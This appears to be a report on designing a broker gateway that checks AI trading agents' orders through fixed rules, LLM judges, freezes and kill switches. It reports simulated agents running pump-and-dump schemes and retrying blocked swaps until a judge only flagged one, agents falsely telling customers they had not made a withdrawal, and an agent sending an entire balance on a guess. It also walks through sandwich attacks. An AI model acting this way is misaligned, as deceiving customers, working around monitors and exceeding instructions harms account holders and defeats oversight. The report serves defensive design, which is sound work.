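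Slow manipulation is harder to notice. Mao and colleagues warn of small changes to a price feed that look plausible one at a time but add up across a portfolio. If someone lowered a feed by 0.4% a day, no daily change would look alarming, but the price would be 3.9% too low after ten days. They argue that detecting this requires monitoring over days or weeks. A gateway could record the gap between two independent feeds and raise an alert when the gap keeps growing.

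A reference price can be badly wrong without any attacker. On 10 March 2026, two days before the $50 million swap, a configuration error at Aave led to the forced sale of about $27 million of borrowers' collateral across 34 accounts, according to Dune. An oracle, a service that supplies prices to smart contracts, had set too low a cap on the value of a token called wstETH, so Aave undervalued the collateral. The *Post-Mortem* on Aave's governance forum proposes rejecting any cap below the current exchange rate plus an allowance for expected growth. A broker could similarly refuse a new reference price that differs sharply from its other sources until someone has reviewed it.

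Averaging prices over time makes a brief distortion less harmful, but it also makes the reference price slower to reflect a real fall. LlamaRisk (2025), in *[ARFC] Ethena USDe Risk Oracle and Automated Freeze Guardian* discusses this problem for USDe, a digital dollar that Aave accepts as collateral. Aave priced USDe as if it were worth the same as USDT, which ignores a temporary dip in USDe's own market but could also hide a lasting loss of value. LlamaRisk proposed a more responsive price together with an automatic freeze. A gateway could require a current price and a short-term average to agree, and hold the order if they don't.

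### How much slippage to allow

If the tolerance is too tight, ordinary price movements make good orders fail. *Why Does My Transaction Fail?* (2025), a study of the Solana blockchain, cites a swap that failed with the error "exceeds desired slippage limit". The customer keeps her tokens when this happens, but she may still pay a network fee, and her portfolio stays out of balance.

If the tolerance is too wide, someone may take advantage of it with a sandwich attack. Return to the $1 million pool, and suppose the customer's sale has a minimum output of 237.38 bond tokens, 0.5% below the quote. An attacker who sees the sale before it executes could do the following:

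1. Sell about 50 stock tokens, which lowers their price in the pool.
2. Let the customer's sale go through at the lower price, so that she receives exactly her minimum.
3. Buy back the 50 stock tokens for less than the first sale brought in.

Before fees, the attacker would make about $30, all of the slippage she allowed. With a 3% tolerance, the profit could reach almost $180.

Early research suggests that most people leave the slippage tolerance at its default. *High-Frequency Trading on Decentralized On-Chain Exchanges* (2020) estimated that Uniswap traders had allowed 1.16% of unexpected slippage on average, and most had allowed about 1%, the default at the time. In its attack experiments, only one of 40 attempts failed, although the network was quiet and the market fairly inactive.

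*Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory* (2022) proposes setting the tolerance tight enough to make an attack unprofitable, but wide enough that the expected cost of a failed trade stays below the cost of an attack. It uses recent price movements to estimate what tolerance would make a trade fail 1%, 5% or 10% of the time. In tests on eight pools, a tolerance that met both conditions was not always possible for trades above $100,000. The customer's $6,000 orders are far below that, but even a small trade can be worth attacking in a thin pool.

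The right tolerance also depends on the asset. Adams and colleagues studied 534,198 Uniswap trades from 2023 and found that total costs averaged about 0.22% for trades between ether and USDC, and 1.4% for PEPE, a joke cryptocurrency. These totals include network fees, which a slippage limit doesn't cover. Still, a 0.5% limit that suits the first market would probably block many trades in the second. Uniswap's example limits range from 0.05% for a large trade between two digital dollars to 1% or more for a new token with little money in its pool.

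On Ethereum, traders can also try to hide their orders by sending them privately to the firms that assemble blocks, instead of to the public waiting area where bots look for trades to exploit. Mao and colleagues estimate that this delays a trade by 50 to 200 milliseconds, which hardly matters for a rebalance. Adams and colleagues found that private submission effectively eliminated slippage from attacks in the 2023 data, but warned that this might change.

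*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) looked for sandwich attacks on supposedly protected trades across six blockchains between July 2023 and June 2026. It found 30,607 on Ethereum and 28 million on Solana, where the attackers made $345 million after fees. The average attack brought in about $20 on Ethereum and $14 on Solana before fees, so trades as small as the customer's could be worth attacking. These figures don't include the share of trades that bots attacked, so they don't show how likely the customer is to suffer an attack.

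The risk seems much lower on some networks. Heimbach and colleagues found only 1,889 attacks on Base, worth about $3,000 in total, and none on Arbitrum. Both are rollups, networks that process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) also found little profitable sandwiching on rollups. About 95% of the patterns that looked like attacks failed basic checks of whether they made economic sense, and the median one lost money. An automatic detector could easily flag ordinary trading as an attack, so a gateway should be cautious about freezing an agent because of such a pattern alone.

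The gateway should keep control of the slippage tolerance after an order fails. Otherwise, the agent might raise it from 0.5% to 1%, then to 5%, until the order executes. The gateway should instead make the agent wait for a better price, use a deeper market or ask the customer. A tight limit suits a routine rebalance, since holding 66% in stocks for another hour rarely matters much. Delay is riskier when a sale is meant to stop losses in a falling market, and a tight limit can then do more harm than the slippage it prevents.

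## Judging whether an action fits the customer's instruction

Suppose the agent correctly sells $6,000 of the customer's stock fund, but then spends the money on speculative shares in one small mining company instead of the bond fund. Each order is under $10,000, the day's total is $12,000, and the account hasn't lost anything yet. If the shares trade actively, the price will also be within 0.5% of the market. The purchase then meets every numerical limit in her mandate, but she asked for a stock fund and a bond fund, not shares in a single company.

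To stop the purchase, the gateway needs an intent check, which compares the decoded action with the agent's stated intent and with the mandate. Comparing the action with the stated intent shows only whether the agent described its order accurately. The check against the mandate is also needed because an agent can accurately describe a purchase the customer didn't want, such as "buy $6,000 of mining shares because they look cheap".

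### What fixed rules can check

One rule for this customer is a list of permitted instruments. If the list contains only her two funds, the gateway rejects an order for the mining shares without having to assess whether they are a good investment. Under another rule, while stocks make up more than 60% of the account, the agent may sell the stock fund and buy the bond fund, but not the reverse.

The third rule measures how far the account would be from its target. The gateway adds up the absolute gaps between each holding's share of the account and its target share, then halves the total. Stocks are now 6 percentage points too high and bonds 6 points too low, so the distance is 6 points.

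| Proposed orders | Stocks | Bonds | Other | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 34% | 0% | 6 |
| Correct rebalance | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0 |
| Reversed rebalance | 72% | 28% | 0% | 12 |
| Correct direction, but $8,000 each way | 58% | 42% | 0% | 2 |
| Sell stocks, buy mining shares | 60% | 34% | 6% | 6 |
| Sell stocks only | 60% | 34% | 6% (cash) | 6 |

If the rule requires a final distance below 1, only the correct rebalance passes. The rule blocks even the $8,000 mistake, which no reasonable order limit could block. The stock sale alone leaves the distance at 6, so the gateway has to apply this rule to both orders together, as with the size and price checks.

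In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) proposes three criteria for deciding which requirements suit rules like these. The gateway must be able to observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule must be precise, and applying it must take little judgement. In his example of a company's purchasing agent, "only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" and "purchases above €5,000 need human approval" both qualify. A requirement that the agent rank suppliers fairly does not, because people can disagree about what is fair. Under his proposal, ambiguous cases go to a person by default. Koch offers the criteria as rules of thumb and has not tested them on working agents.

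### Where an instruction needs interpretation

Fixed rules work well for a 60/40 target, but many customers will give vaguer instructions. Suppose a customer's account is back at 60/40 and she tells her agent to "reduce my risk". The agent could move money from stocks to bonds, hold more cash, switch to a steadier stock fund, or buy options that pay out if the market falls. These are all reasonable readings, but her existing rules would block each one for moving the account away from 60/40 or using instruments that aren't on her list.

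Looser rules can let through orders that don't fit the customer's instruction. If the broker drops the target and permits 50 funds, the agent could decide that more variety means less risk and buy a volatile technology fund. Mao and colleagues distinguish agents that act within policy constraints from fully autonomous ones, for which people set only high-level goals and constraints. When the customer specifies less, there is less to check an order against.

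A vague instruction can also leave out basic details. *Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of agents that operate computers, includes a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received an ambiguous request to transfer money. The agent guessed both the amount and the account, and sent the entire $2,350 balance. A rule that only requires an amount wouldn't have caught this mistake, because the agent supplied an amount that the user hadn't given. An LLM judge, a large language model that reads an action and its context and gives a verdict, identified the mistake afterwards, but it had notes explaining what kind of mistake to look for in that task.

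In other cases, the right details come from an untrusted source. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives the example of a user who says "pay the bill from bills.txt". The agent opens the file and finds an account number it has never used before. Blocking new payees would stop a payment the user asked for, but accepting any account number in a file would be easy to abuse. *Agent-Sentry* uses rules for the clearer cases and sends the rest to an LLM judge, which sees the user's request, the proposed payment, the agent's recent actions, and where each detail came from.

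Operators can remove some vagueness before the agent starts. In *NOMOS* (2026), a language model translates a written policy into fixed rules once, and ordinary software then applies the rules to each action. For one airline policy, a model running on the operator's own computers produced ten rules in 40 calls, and the checks then needed no model calls.

A broker could do the same with "reduce my risk". A model might propose "hold 50% stocks and 50% bonds, and nothing else", and the customer could accept or change this in the broker's app. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that such translation can make a layer unpredictable when people expect it to be predictable. Translating only once reduces this problem, because the customer can read the rules before they take effect and the rules don't change from one order to the next. But no one can write every rule in advance.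 If the customer says "sell if the news about the banks gets serious", a person or a program has to read the news and judge whether it is serious.

### How an LLM judge works

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Says Yes*, describe an LLM judge placed in front of a simulated cryptocurrency exchange. Ten AI agents traded there, and the judge reviewed their actions before the exchange received them:

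1. An agent proposes one or more financial actions, such as a purchase or the launch of a new token. The software running the simulation collects them in a batch.
2. A set of rules and statistics produces hints for the judge. The ten registered rules look for patterns such as wash trading, excessive leverage, concentrated holdings and deceptive messages.
3. The judge receives the proposed actions, the agent's name, the current round, a limited memory, up to five messages the agent sent earlier, and the hints.
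4. For each action, the judge picks one of seven kinds of misconduct, or none, and gives a verdict of allow, flag or block.
5. The software withholds blocked actions. It does not hold back allowed or flagged ones, but it records a risk signal for those with a flag.

Li and colleagues did not give the judge the agent's assigned role, its latest reasoning, the messages it had received or the other agents' messages. They wanted to learn what a judge would miss when working mainly from one agent's requests, so they did not design the judge to be the best possible detector.

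Their judge checked for market manipulation and had no customer mandate to compare the trades against. A retail broker would need to give its judge the customer's instruction in her own words, her limits, the decoded orders, her holdings before and after them, and her recent trades. The judge would then check whether the orders fit the instruction.

*ReguSim* (2026), which tests how well language models apply financial rules, contains a prompt that a broker could adapt. The prompt asks the model whether an order is acceptable given the rules and the state of the portfolio, and tells it to treat the trader's reasons only as claims to check. The model must answer in a fixed format with a yes or no, the type of problem, a confidence between 0 and 1, its reasoning, and the evidence it relied on. A fixed format matters because ordinary software has to enforce the answer and can't act reliably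 on free-form text.

There is good evidence for checking an agent's account of its own actions. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether agents followed banking conduct rules and found 287 episodes in which they broke one. In 26.1% of these, two LLM judges agreed that the agent had told the customer it had not done something it had just done.

Some of the cases had a mundane cause. The model wrote a list of actions and then a message to the customer in the same reply. Halfway through the message, it noticed and corrected an error in a date calculation, but the list already contained the withdrawal. The test may have encouraged such denials, because the customer's scripted follow-up question assumed that the agent had refused. Text an agent reads while working can also change what it proposes or declares. For both reasons, the judge should rely on the decoded action wherever it conflicts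 with the agent's description.

### The verdicts on 5,435 actions

Li and colleagues ran their exchange eight times, for 72 rounds each, and switched the judge on in four of the runs. In those four, it reviewed 5,435 recorded actions and classed 2,878 as possible misconduct. It blocked 503 of these, flagged 2,109 and allowed 266.

| Suspected misconduct | Actions | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
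| Pump-and-dump (promoting an asset, then selling it to the people who bought) | 452 | 207 | 45.8% |
| Exploiting a pool's liquidity | 509 | 138 | 27.1% |
| Deceptive messaging | 156 | 20 | 12.8% |
| Coordinated manipulation | 961 | 108 | 11.2% |
| Wash trading | 745 | 30 | 4.0% |
| Spoofing (placing orders to mislead others, then cancelling them) | 41 | 0 | 0% |
| Front-running (trading ahead of an order one knows is coming) | 14 | 0 | 0% |

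The judge detected possible misconduct in more than half of the actions it reviewed but withheld only 9.3% of them. It flagged nearly three quarters of the suspicious actions, but a flag, like SAFR's "observe" outcome, does not stop an action.

The figures do not measure the judge's accuracy. The same system chose both the category and the verdict, so it is unclear how many of the 745 suspected wash trades were wash trades. Li and colleagues also did not keep the exchange's responses to individual requests, so it is unclear how many of the allowed and flagged actions went through. The exchange may have rejected some of them for other reasons.

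The high rate of suspicion is also unsurprising, because all ten agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and several had instructions to behave badly. The "whale's" instructions, for instance, were to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit. A judge would presumably find far less to flag in ordinary retail agents.

### When each order looks harmless

The low block rates for wash trading and coordinated manipulation are partly due to the misconduct being visible only across several trades. In wash trading, someone trades with themselves to make an asset look popular. Suppose one person controls two accounts. An agent for the first account sells 100 tokens to an agent for the second at the market price, buys them back ten minutes later, and repeats this all afternoon. Each trade is small and fairly priced, and the seller owns the tokens. A gateway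 checking one sale can't detect the round trips or the common owner that make this trading misconduct.

Coordinated trading is even harder to judge, because the accounts can belong to different people. Two agents that buy the same token at the same time may have read the same news. Li and colleagues count such trades as coordinated only if there was also a plan, public or private, and the agents took complementary actions. The plan may be in messages that never pass through the gateway.

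One of their simulated schemes, involving a token called MOON, shows how little the individual verdicts may matter:

- In round 1, an agent named GoldenWhale created the token and ended with 35 million of them. It privately asked CryptoGuru, the promoter, to build "community momentum". The judge flagged the launch.
- In round 2, CryptoGuru bought some MOON and publicly predicted a three- to fivefold rise. HappyTrader, a small investor, bought 1.8 million tokens and cited the promotion. The judge flagged CryptoGuru's purchase and allowed HappyTrader's.
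- In round 3, GoldenWhale and CryptoGuru both announced that they had sold tokens. In fact the judge had blocked both sales.
- In rounds 49 to 52, GoldenWhale tried to swap its tokens four times, and the judge blocked each attempt.
- In round 53, GoldenWhale tried again. This time the judge only flagged the request, and by the end of the round GoldenWhale had no MOON left.

The roles prescribed this kind of scheme and named MOON as an example, so the agents did not invent it. The logs also can't prove that the flagged request caused the balance to fall, or that anyone lost money. Still, blocking a request four times is of little use if the agent can keep trying until it gets a different verdict. Li and colleagues recommend keeping a block in the record the gateway consults when judging later requests, including those from other accounts. They add that a gateway shouldn't treat every flag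 as proof of misconduct.

Fixed rules can catch some of these sequences if the gateway holds the right data. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran 1,680 simulated trading sessions with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Every conduct alert concerned a self-match, in which an agent's order would trade with another of its own orders. Rules that rejected such orders eliminated the alerts, but under one version Sonnet completed about 15% fewer trades on both sides of the market. Reminding the agents of the conduct rules worked less reliably. It reduced Sonnet's alerts, but Haiku traded less without any detectable improvement.

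*AgentCap* (2026) applies the same idea to a whole session. Its policy can require an agent to complete certain steps before it takes an action, and can forbid particular combinations of actions. A broker might use this to stop an agent from adding a new payee and paying them in the same session, even though it permits each step separately. These rules only block combinations that someone has anticipated. A judge that reads the whole sequence might detect a new one, but it needs access to the earlier orders and messages.

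### Whether a model may authorise a payment

Designers of these systems disagree about whether a language model's approval should ever be enough to move money. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) argue that it should not be in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note. They divide a payment into three layers: an agent works out what the user wants and proposes a payment, fixed rules decide whether to authorise it, and the payment system carries it out. Fraud-detection models can inform the controls in the second layer but must not authorise anything.

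Davidovic and Tourpe favor a broker with fixed rules mainly because its decisions can be reproduced. They argue that adjusting a language model's settings can make its answers more predictable, but doesn't guarantee the same result every time or give each decision a clear legal meaning. If the customer disputes a payment, a broker with fixed rules can rerun the request through the same rules and show why it passed. They present this as a way to think about payments, not as a tested design or an official IMF position.

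GOLDAi's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a Financial Stability Board consultation, argues similarly that "models may propose; institutions determine". Malka Sprung, the company's founder, develops the argument in an accompanying working paper, where she discloses a commercial interest and a pending patent. She acknowledges that turning a policy into rules is itself interpretation, that a faulty rule will produce the same wrong answer every time, and that broad principles and new situations still need human judgement.

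A legal version of the argument is less convincing. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) claims that an LLM filter can't satisfy the US market access rule, because even one that blocked 99.9% of non-compliant trades could not guarantee compliance. It bases this on the requirement that a broker have "exclusive control" of its risk checks, but that phrase is about who controls the checks, not whether they are infallible. The argument does apply to a broker that replaces its credit and size limits with a model, since fixed rules can test those limits exactly, but it is a weak objection to keeping the limits and adding a model to look for other problems.

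The argument for letting models authorise actions is that no fixed rule can tell whether a new account number is the one the user meant, as with the bill in the text file. A system without a model must therefore either refuse many legitimate payments or keep asking people. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a design in which software blocks any action that would change something until a model finds that all the policy's conditions for it are met. The model must base this finding on facts that other tools have confirmed and, where the policy requires it, on the user's consent. This design can approve reasonable requests that nobody wrote a rule for, but if the model wrongly finds that a condition is met, the action can go ahead.

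*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) compared an LLM judge with a set of rules on the same cryptocurrency transactions. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, prevented 58.3% of 60 harmful cases. The rules, which examined each transaction's effects on the wallet and enforced limits when it ran, prevented 93.3%. Ghosh designed both the rules and the test cases, so the results probably overstate the rules' advantage.

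The kinds of mistakes are more informative than the totals. The judge flagged every large trade without a minimum price before anything had gone wrong, but it also refused harmless trades of this kind. It did badly when a fraudulent service looked just like a genuine one, while the rules detected that money would leave the wallet and nothing would come back. Ghosh concludes that the judge and the rules complement each other.

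Supporters of rules seem right that nobody should release money that may be impossible to recover based only on a decision they can't predict or reproduce. Supporters of using a model also seem right that rules will pass some actions the customer never wanted, because rules can't be used to interpret her instruction. The two positions are compatible if the model can object to an action but not approve one.

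### Letting the model only tighten the decision

In the combined design, the fixed rules and the LLM judge each return pass, escalate or reject, and the gateway follows the stricter answer. If pass counts as 0, escalate as 1 and reject as 2, then:

outcome = max(rules' verdict, judge's verdict)

The final decision can never be more lenient than the rules' verdict. The judge therefore can't approve anything the rules reject, even if it makes a mistake, gives inconsistent answers or is misled by a persuasive explanation.

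Suppose the customer now permits several funds, keeps her numerical limits, and has told her agent to reduce her risk without setting a new target. Some possible outcomes would be:

| Proposed action | Fixed rules | LLM judge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move $6,000 from the stock fund to the bond fund | Pass | Pass | Goes ahead |
| Buy $6,000 of mining shares | Reject (not on her list) | Pass | Rejected |
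| Sell $12,000 of stocks because "a crash is coming" | Reject (over her order limit) | Pass | Rejected |
| Move $6,000 from the bond fund to a permitted technology fund | Pass | Reject | Rejected |
| Move $6,000 from the stock fund to a permitted gold fund | Pass | Escalate | She decides |
| Move $6,000 from the stock fund to the bond fund, but the judge fails to answer | Pass | None | She decides |

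The technology fund purchase shows why the judge is needed, since the rules alone would have allowed it. The last row also matters because if the gateway treated a missing response from the judge as a pass, anyone who could crash or overload the judge could remove the check.

*VeriWeave Govern* (2026) similarly lets language models classify requests, find evidence and explain decisions, but treats their output as untrusted until fixed controls have validated it. A denial takes priority over other verdicts. In its tests, a language model changed three consensus verdicts from deny to review. A gateway that let the model make the rules' decisions less strict would have sent those three cases to a person, who might have approved them.

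There is also some evidence that rules and an LLM judge work well together. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a rule layer and several LLM judges on 560 agent actions that a gate should have blocked, counting a referral to a person as a catch. The rules missed 13.4% and one judge missed 10.5%, but only 1.3% got past both. Two judges that each missed 10.5% had more misses in common, and 5.2% got past both. For a broker that already has rules and one judge, a second judge may therefore add less than its accuracy suggests.

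The actions in Yang's test came from computing rather than finance, and nobody was adapting them to get past the gate. The rules missed 52.9% of the actions in a set they had not been designed for. A broker shouldn't expect the 1.3% figure to hold for its own customers.

The main drawback of the combined design is the number of interruptions. The judge can't turn an escalation into a pass, so if the rules escalate every new payee, the user who asked the agent to pay the bill in the file must still confirm the account number. That seems reasonable for a $500 bill, but it would be impractical for an agent that buys data from hundreds of websites at 32 cents a time. The broker could instead write a rule that passes payments under $1 to new payees, up to a total of $20 a day, and have the judge check those payments for anything odd.

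Repeated questions can also show where a rule is missing. If the customer turns down the gold fund three times, the broker could offer to take it off her list, and the gateway would no longer need a model to recognise the problem. GOLDAi cites a bank with a similar process, in which an AI agent proposes new fraud detection rules and the bank's analysts review and approve each one before it takes effect.

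## Verdicts, automatic freezes and restarting

If an order fails the rule checks or the LLM judge's review, rejecting it is usually enough. But an agent that has sent 20 bad orders in a minute will probably send more, so the gateway sometimes has to restrict the agent as well. SAFR's four outcomes each apply to a single action, so a broker has to add its own ways to restrict an agent. The table lists the options from mildest to most severe.

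| Response | Example | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the request | A $12,000 order under a $10,000 limit | The agent can send a corrected order |
| Escalate it | A purchase that may or may not suit her instruction | The agent can do other things while she decides |
| Allow only orders that reduce risk | Two odd purchases in one morning | The agent can cancel orders and sell holdings for cash |
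| Freeze the agent | 50 nearly identical orders in a minute | The agent can read balances, and she can trade by hand |
| Freeze the account | A login from a new device, followed by higher limits and a new payee | Nobody can trade or withdraw until the broker has confirmed who she is |

A rejection should come with a reason. Coinbase refuses any order that would exceed one of the customer's limits, and its error message gives the amount left under that limit. An honest agent can then wait or ask the customer what to do. It might also shrink the order to fit, which is unhelpful if it has already sold $6,000 of stocks and can now buy only $4,000 of bonds. Hiding the amount left would achieve little, since Coinbase gives agents a tool for looking up their limits.

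"Reduces risk" needs an exact definition, and a simple one is that the order must shrink one holding without opening or enlarging another. Selling stocks for cash meets this definition, but so does selling $6,000 of bonds, the first half of the reversed rebalance. Under this rule, an agent that has misread the news could sell everything. Coinbase exempts closing a position from its spend limits, which makes sense for traders who might otherwise be stuck in a losing position. The customer with the two funds has borrowed nothing, so her gateway can keep the $10,000 limit on sales even in this mode.

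### What the approver needs to see

When the gateway escalates a request, the customer needs to know what the order is, why the gateway stopped it, and what will happen if she doesn't answer. For example, the broker's app might show her: "Your agent wants to move $6,000 from your stock fund to a gold fund. It has never bought this fund before. Stocks would go from 60% to 54% of your account. If you don't answer by 3:15 pm, we won't move the money."

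If the account holder doesn't answer a request to approve an order, the gateway should treat that as a refusal. Otherwise, an agent could get an order through by sending it while she is asleep. Her approval should cover only that order, and the gateway should check the price and her holdings again when she answers.

Some approvals currently depend on which AI app the customer uses. Coinbase tested several and found that Claude previews an order and asks for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT creates it in one turn. Coinbase suggests prompting for confirmation with weaker models, because they may choose the wrong product, such as ETH-USD instead of ETH-USDC. A customer who switches apps could lose a safeguard without noticing, which is another reason for the broker to ask for approval in its own app.

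Approval also becomes less reliable as the number of requests grows. If the gateway holds 20 requests a day and one in 200 is wrong, the approver will see a bad request about once every ten days, and could easily have stopped reading them by then. The evidence for this comes from incidents, such as when a Citigroup trader dismissed a list of 711 warnings, but one incident can't show how many requests a person can handle.

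The gateway could limit the questions to, say, three a day and reject any further requests that need her approval. This would also stop an agent from wearing her down by repeatedly asking for nearly the same thing.

### Coinbase's auto-stop and the states of a freeze

A freeze is easier to design as a state machine, meaning a program that is always in one of a few states and moves between them only when particular events occur. A gateway could use four:

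- **Active.** The agent's orders go through the normal checks. If a trigger fires, the gateway moves to "stopping".
- **Stopping.** The gateway accepts no new orders and asks the exchange to cancel the open ones. Some may fill before the cancellation arrives, so this state lasts until the exchange has confirmed what happened to each order.
- **Frozen.** The agent can read balances but can't trade or pay. Only the customer can end this state.
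- **Trial.** The agent can trade again with lower limits, perhaps $1,000 an order. After a day without problems it returns to "active", and another trigger sends it back to "stopping".

Coinbase's auto-stop is a simpler version. The customer sets a maximum percentage loss for a portfolio. If the portfolio loses more than that, the agent stops placing trades until she turns trading back on in the Coinbase app, according to PYMNTS. The Paypers gives 5% as an example, the same limit as in the mandate of the customer with $100,000.

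After a correct rebalance, she has $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds. If stocks then fall by 8% and bonds by 1%, her account is worth $94,800, which is below $95,000, so the stop trips. The agent stays stopped even if the account recovers to $96,000 the next day, because a rise in the market is poor evidence that an agent works properly, and because an account hovering around $95,000 would otherwise switch the agent on and off all day.

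The 5% loss limit needs a clear starting value. If the stop still measures from $100,000 when she restarts the agent at $94,800, it will trip again at once. If it measures from the new value, each restart permits another 5% loss, and by the third stop she could have lost more than 14% of her original money. The app should show her the new threshold before she restarts the agent. It should also exclude deposits and withdrawals from the loss calculation. Otherwise, withdrawing $6,000 would trip the stop, and depositing $10,000 could hide a real loss.

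Coinbase's wording covers new trades but doesn't specify what happens to orders already waiting in the market. Cancelling them all is simple but can leave a set of trades incomplete, for example when stocks have been sold but the matching bonds haven't been bought. The broker should then tell the customer and offer to complete the purchase. The gateway should usually keep a stop-loss order, which sells a holding if its price falls to a set level, because cancelling it would remove protection the customer had chosen.

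The freeze should normally leave her holdings alone too. Selling them automatically could turn a temporary fall into a permanent loss. But if she has borrowed money in the account, the lender may require a sale whether or not the agent is working.

A freeze also has to cover every way of moving money. On Coinbase, a spend limit of 0 pauses all of an agent's orders. But spend limits don't apply to conversions or to transfers between the customer's portfolios, and x402 payments have separate limits, including a maximum of 5 USDC each. To cut the agent off completely, the customer has to revoke its connection in her account's security settings. Coinbase warns that clearing the chat or deleting the agent's local instructions doesn't cut off its access.

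The broker should notify the customer of a freeze through its own app, since an agent with access to her email could delete an emailed notice before she reads it. The notice should state what triggered the freeze and list her remaining holdings and any unfinished orders. When she restarts the agent, the gateway should discard the agent's old requests and make it start from her current holdings.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

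On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million because its software kept sending unwanted orders. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the software was a router that split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the market.

Knight had installed new code on the router to support a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that day. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

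A technician then forgot to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. When orders with the reused flag reached that server, they started Power Peg. Without its counter, the function kept sending child orders long after it had filled the parent orders.

In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million executions, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the volume.

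Most of Knight's checks came before the router, when the 212 parent orders were still normal. The router had no adequate check on the orders it sent out and no procedure for halting itself. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to any control that could stop orders. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in under a second. Knight already used automatic stops in one of its trading groups, where some strategies shut down when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

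Senior staff at Knight saw the positions growing when the market opened, but the account mixed trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Their monitoring screen displayed no limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Earlier that morning, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read such messages when they arrived.

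Staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

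A gateway can prevent this kind of runaway trading by comparing the orders it approves with the trades the exchange reports. If it has approved a sale of 120 shares and the exchange reports 121 sold, it should freeze the agent's orders immediately. Normal market activity can't explain the extra share, so the gateway doesn't need to wait for a large loss.

### Choosing the triggers

Loss is the most obvious trigger, but it comes late and can result from a bad market as well as a bad agent. If the customer has 60% of her portfolio in stocks and her bonds hold their value, a fall of about 8.3% in stocks trips her stop even though her agent has done nothing wrong. Other triggers are based on the agent's behaviour or the information it relies on.

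| Trigger | Possible setting | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Account below $95,000 | The reversed rebalance, which costs nothing until prices move |
| Rejection rate | Three rejections in ten minutes | Harmful orders that pass every check |
| Order rate | More than ten messages a minute | A single large mistake, such as Lobstar Wilde's transfer |
| Deviation from past behaviour | An order five times its usual size | Slow changes, and a new agent's early mistakes |
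| Loss of market data | No new price for ten seconds | A feed that keeps supplying wrong prices |

The rejection rate is useful against an agent that keeps trying until something works. In the MOON simulation, the judge blocked an agent's swap four times, then flagged the fifth attempt instead of blocking it. A freeze after three rejections would have ended the attempts if the gateway had counted them over a long enough period. But a faulty rule or price feed can also cause rejections. If hundreds of customers' agents reach the limit at once, the broker should check its own gateway before blaming the agents.

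In October 2011, the year before its large loss, Knight tested its backup systems over a weekend, and one of its trading desks was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday. The desk's automated quotes cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. A trigger that checked only for missing prices might not have fired, because the software was still receiving data. This is another reason to check each price's timestamp and compare the price with a second source.

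After that loss, Knight limited the system's hours and made it stop quoting after completing a trade. According to the SEC, Knight did not consider more broadly whether other systems could send mistaken orders. A broker could make the same mistake by adding one narrow trigger after each incident.

The gateway's response should depend on how strong the evidence is. A sale of more shares than the gateway approved justifies an immediate freeze. An unusually large order may only mean that the customer has changed her plans, so the gateway should ask her before freezing the agent. Too many sensitive triggers would stop agents that were working properly.

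### Kill functions

The European Commission's RTS 6 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have an emergency stop, which it calls "kill functionality". A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses, including clients' orders where applicable. It must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order.

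ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm with several trading systems can use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a literal stop button. But a single decision must be enough to withdraw all of its orders at once, or any subset of them.

Trading venues have a similar power. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders on request when the member is technically unable to cancel them itself. This is a useful backup because the fault that sends bad orders may also stop a firm from cancelling them. The venue must also be able to cancel orders when its order book contains erroneous duplicates or after a suspension.

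Cancelling unexecuted orders does not undo completed trades. At Knight, a kill function would have stopped the positions from growing but would not have closed those the firm already held. RTS 6 therefore also requires arrangements to manage outstanding positions. A firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading.

RTS 6 requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. Knight averaged about 7,400 executions every five seconds, so an alert that a person must read is too slow for a fast fault, although it may be quick enough for an agent that trades twice a month.

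A retail broker can use the same method to freeze one agent if every order an agent places carries that agent's label. The broker can then cancel that agent's orders and leave the customer's own in place. If the agent has logged in with the customer's password, the broker can't tell their orders apart and may have to freeze the whole account.

### When the checking service is down

If the gateway's own checks stop working, the gateway can either fail closed, blocking all orders until the checks work again, or fail open, letting orders through unchecked.

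Coinbase fails closed in one respect, by refusing any order it can't value when a spend limit applies. This protects only customers who have set a limit, because Coinbase applies no cap by default.

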